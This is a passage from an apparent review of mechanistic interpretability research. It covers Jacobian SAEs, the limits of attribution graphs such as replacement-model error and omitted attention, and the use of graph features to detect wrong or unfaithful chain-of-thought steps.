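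A Jacobian describes only small changes, so Farnik and colleagues tested larger ones. They lowered active input features, whose typical activity was 2.5, by 1, and in 97.7% of cases the Jacobian closely predicted the size of the change in the output feature. The inputs may still interact. A product such as $s_1 s_2$ changes linearly with either factor while the other stays fixed, but each factor's effect depends on the other's value.

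Farnik and colleagues argue that a transcoder feature indicates that an MLP performs some computation related to a concept, whereas a Jacobian SAE shows which few input features produced a given output feature. That would be a natural way to represent an operation. So far, though, the method covers one MLP layer at a time and leaves out attention. The researchers also found the connected pairs of input and output features subtle to interpret and left a proper study of them to later work, so there is no example yet as clear as "6 + 9".

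### What an attribution graph leaves out

The evidence from attribution graphs depends on the replacement model, which is far from perfect. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest transcoder had a reconstruction error of 21.7%. Ameisen and colleagues also tested the replacement for a smaller, 18-layer model, without error terms. On prompts that the original model completed correctly but without great confidence, the replacement chose the same next token as the original only half the time.

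The error terms restore the correct output on a given prompt but do not explain it. They influence later features, but the graph doesn't show what produced them. In one case, the model refused a disguised request for malicious code, but the researchers could not trace how it had recognised the request because almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error terms.

A replacement model can also produce the right activations through different steps from the original model's. For a prompt that pairs Copenhagen with its country, transcoders trained separately for each layer produced a graph with a long chain of Copenhagen features activating each other, while the cross-layer transcoder reduced the chain to features in the first layer. The simpler graph is easier to follow but may misrepresent how the original model works. When the researchers changed an activation in both models, the effects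 pointed in similar directions one layer later (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

Interventions in the original model are the main safeguard, but some are more informative than others. Lindsey and colleagues hold activations at their changed values up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that some effects on features before that layer agree with the graph. They therefore regard effects on the model's output as the most important evidence. The answers "Sacramento" and 1998 are convincing because they are effects of this kind. In many experiments, the researchers also tried several layer ranges and used the one with the largest effect, so the sizes of the effects are less reliable than their direction.

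Fixed attention patterns are a more serious problem for research on operations. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally" by finding the earlier "Aunt" and copying the next word. The graph shows only that the earlier "Sally" led to the output "Sally". In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the correct option without showing how the model selected 1945. A model's comparison of 50 km/h with a newly calculated 60 might also depend on attention, in which case the graph would omit the most interesting step of a self-correction.

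People also choose the labels. In *Circuit Tracing*, the researchers first thought the "6 + 9" feature represented sums ending in 5, because a number ending in 5 came next in the examples. They corrected this after plotting the feature on all 10,000 sums. They had confused a feature that carries out part of a step with one that holds the step's result. Few subjects other than arithmetic can be checked so completely. People also choose how to group features, although Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before measuring the effects of interventions.

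*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) used a language model, rather than people, to group features by their descriptions. On questions about capitals like the Dallas one, the model produced a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 cases. This makes it less likely that the Texas step depends on one team's judgement. But the model's training data also includes the fact that Dallas is in Texas, so its grouping may be biased toward the expected step, just as a person's would be. *ADAG* (2026) automatically describes what feeds into each group and what the group contributes to, which could help prevent mistakes like the one about "6 + 9".

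Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose the published examples from these successes. The examples show that some features take part in operations, but not how common such features are.

### Graphs for chains of thought

An attribution graph explains one output token, while a reasoning model may generate thousands before it answers. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) replaced the MLPs of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with transcoders and built an attribution graph for each step of a chain of thought. They summarised each graph by properties such as the number of active features, the strength of their influence and the density of connections, and trained a classifier to predict from these properties whether the step was wrong.

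The table gives the AUC for telling wrong steps from correct ones.

| Task | Best other method | Graph classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Logical expressions | 58.8% | 75.9% |
| Arithmetic | 76.5% | 92.5% |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 62.6% | 70.2% |

The graphs clearly contain information about errors in arithmetic. The classifier was much less reliable on the school problems, where a setting that caught 95% of wrong steps also flagged about 80% of the correct ones. Unlike most of the other methods, the classifier was trained on labelled steps, which may explain part of its advantage.

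The classifier uses only the shape of a graph, not the meaning of its features, so it could detect that a calculation went unusually without identifying which operation failed. Zhao and colleagues found that the signs of error differed between types of task, which suggests that faulty reasoning has no single pattern. In exploratory experiments, they also corrected some mistakes by changing individual transcoder features. This is closer to the evidence needed to show that a feature captures an operation, especially if the change affects one step and leaves the rest intact.

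Zhao and colleagues avoided reasoning models because search and backtracking can obscure the computation within a single step, so their results concern calculation more than the reflection and self-correction that most SAE studies examine. Their method also took too many resources to use routinely.

*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces only selected tokens and combines the results into a graph for each sentence. This makes longer texts easier to trace, but what the graph explains depends on which tokens are selected. For a sentence beginning "Wait, 180 divided by 3 is 60", tracing "Wait" could help explain why the model returned to the calculation, while tracing "60" could help explain how it got the new answer.

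Researchers can also measure one step's influence on another without features. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) introduces AttriCoT, which divides a chain of thought into units of text, leaves out one at a time and estimates how the probability of each later unit depends on the earlier ones. Across five datasets and four reasoning models, its estimates matched the models' behaviour better than those of other methods. In the train example, such a test could show that the corrected speed depends on the sentence giving the distance, but not whether the model divided 180 by 3 or recalled the answer, because both would depend on that sentence.
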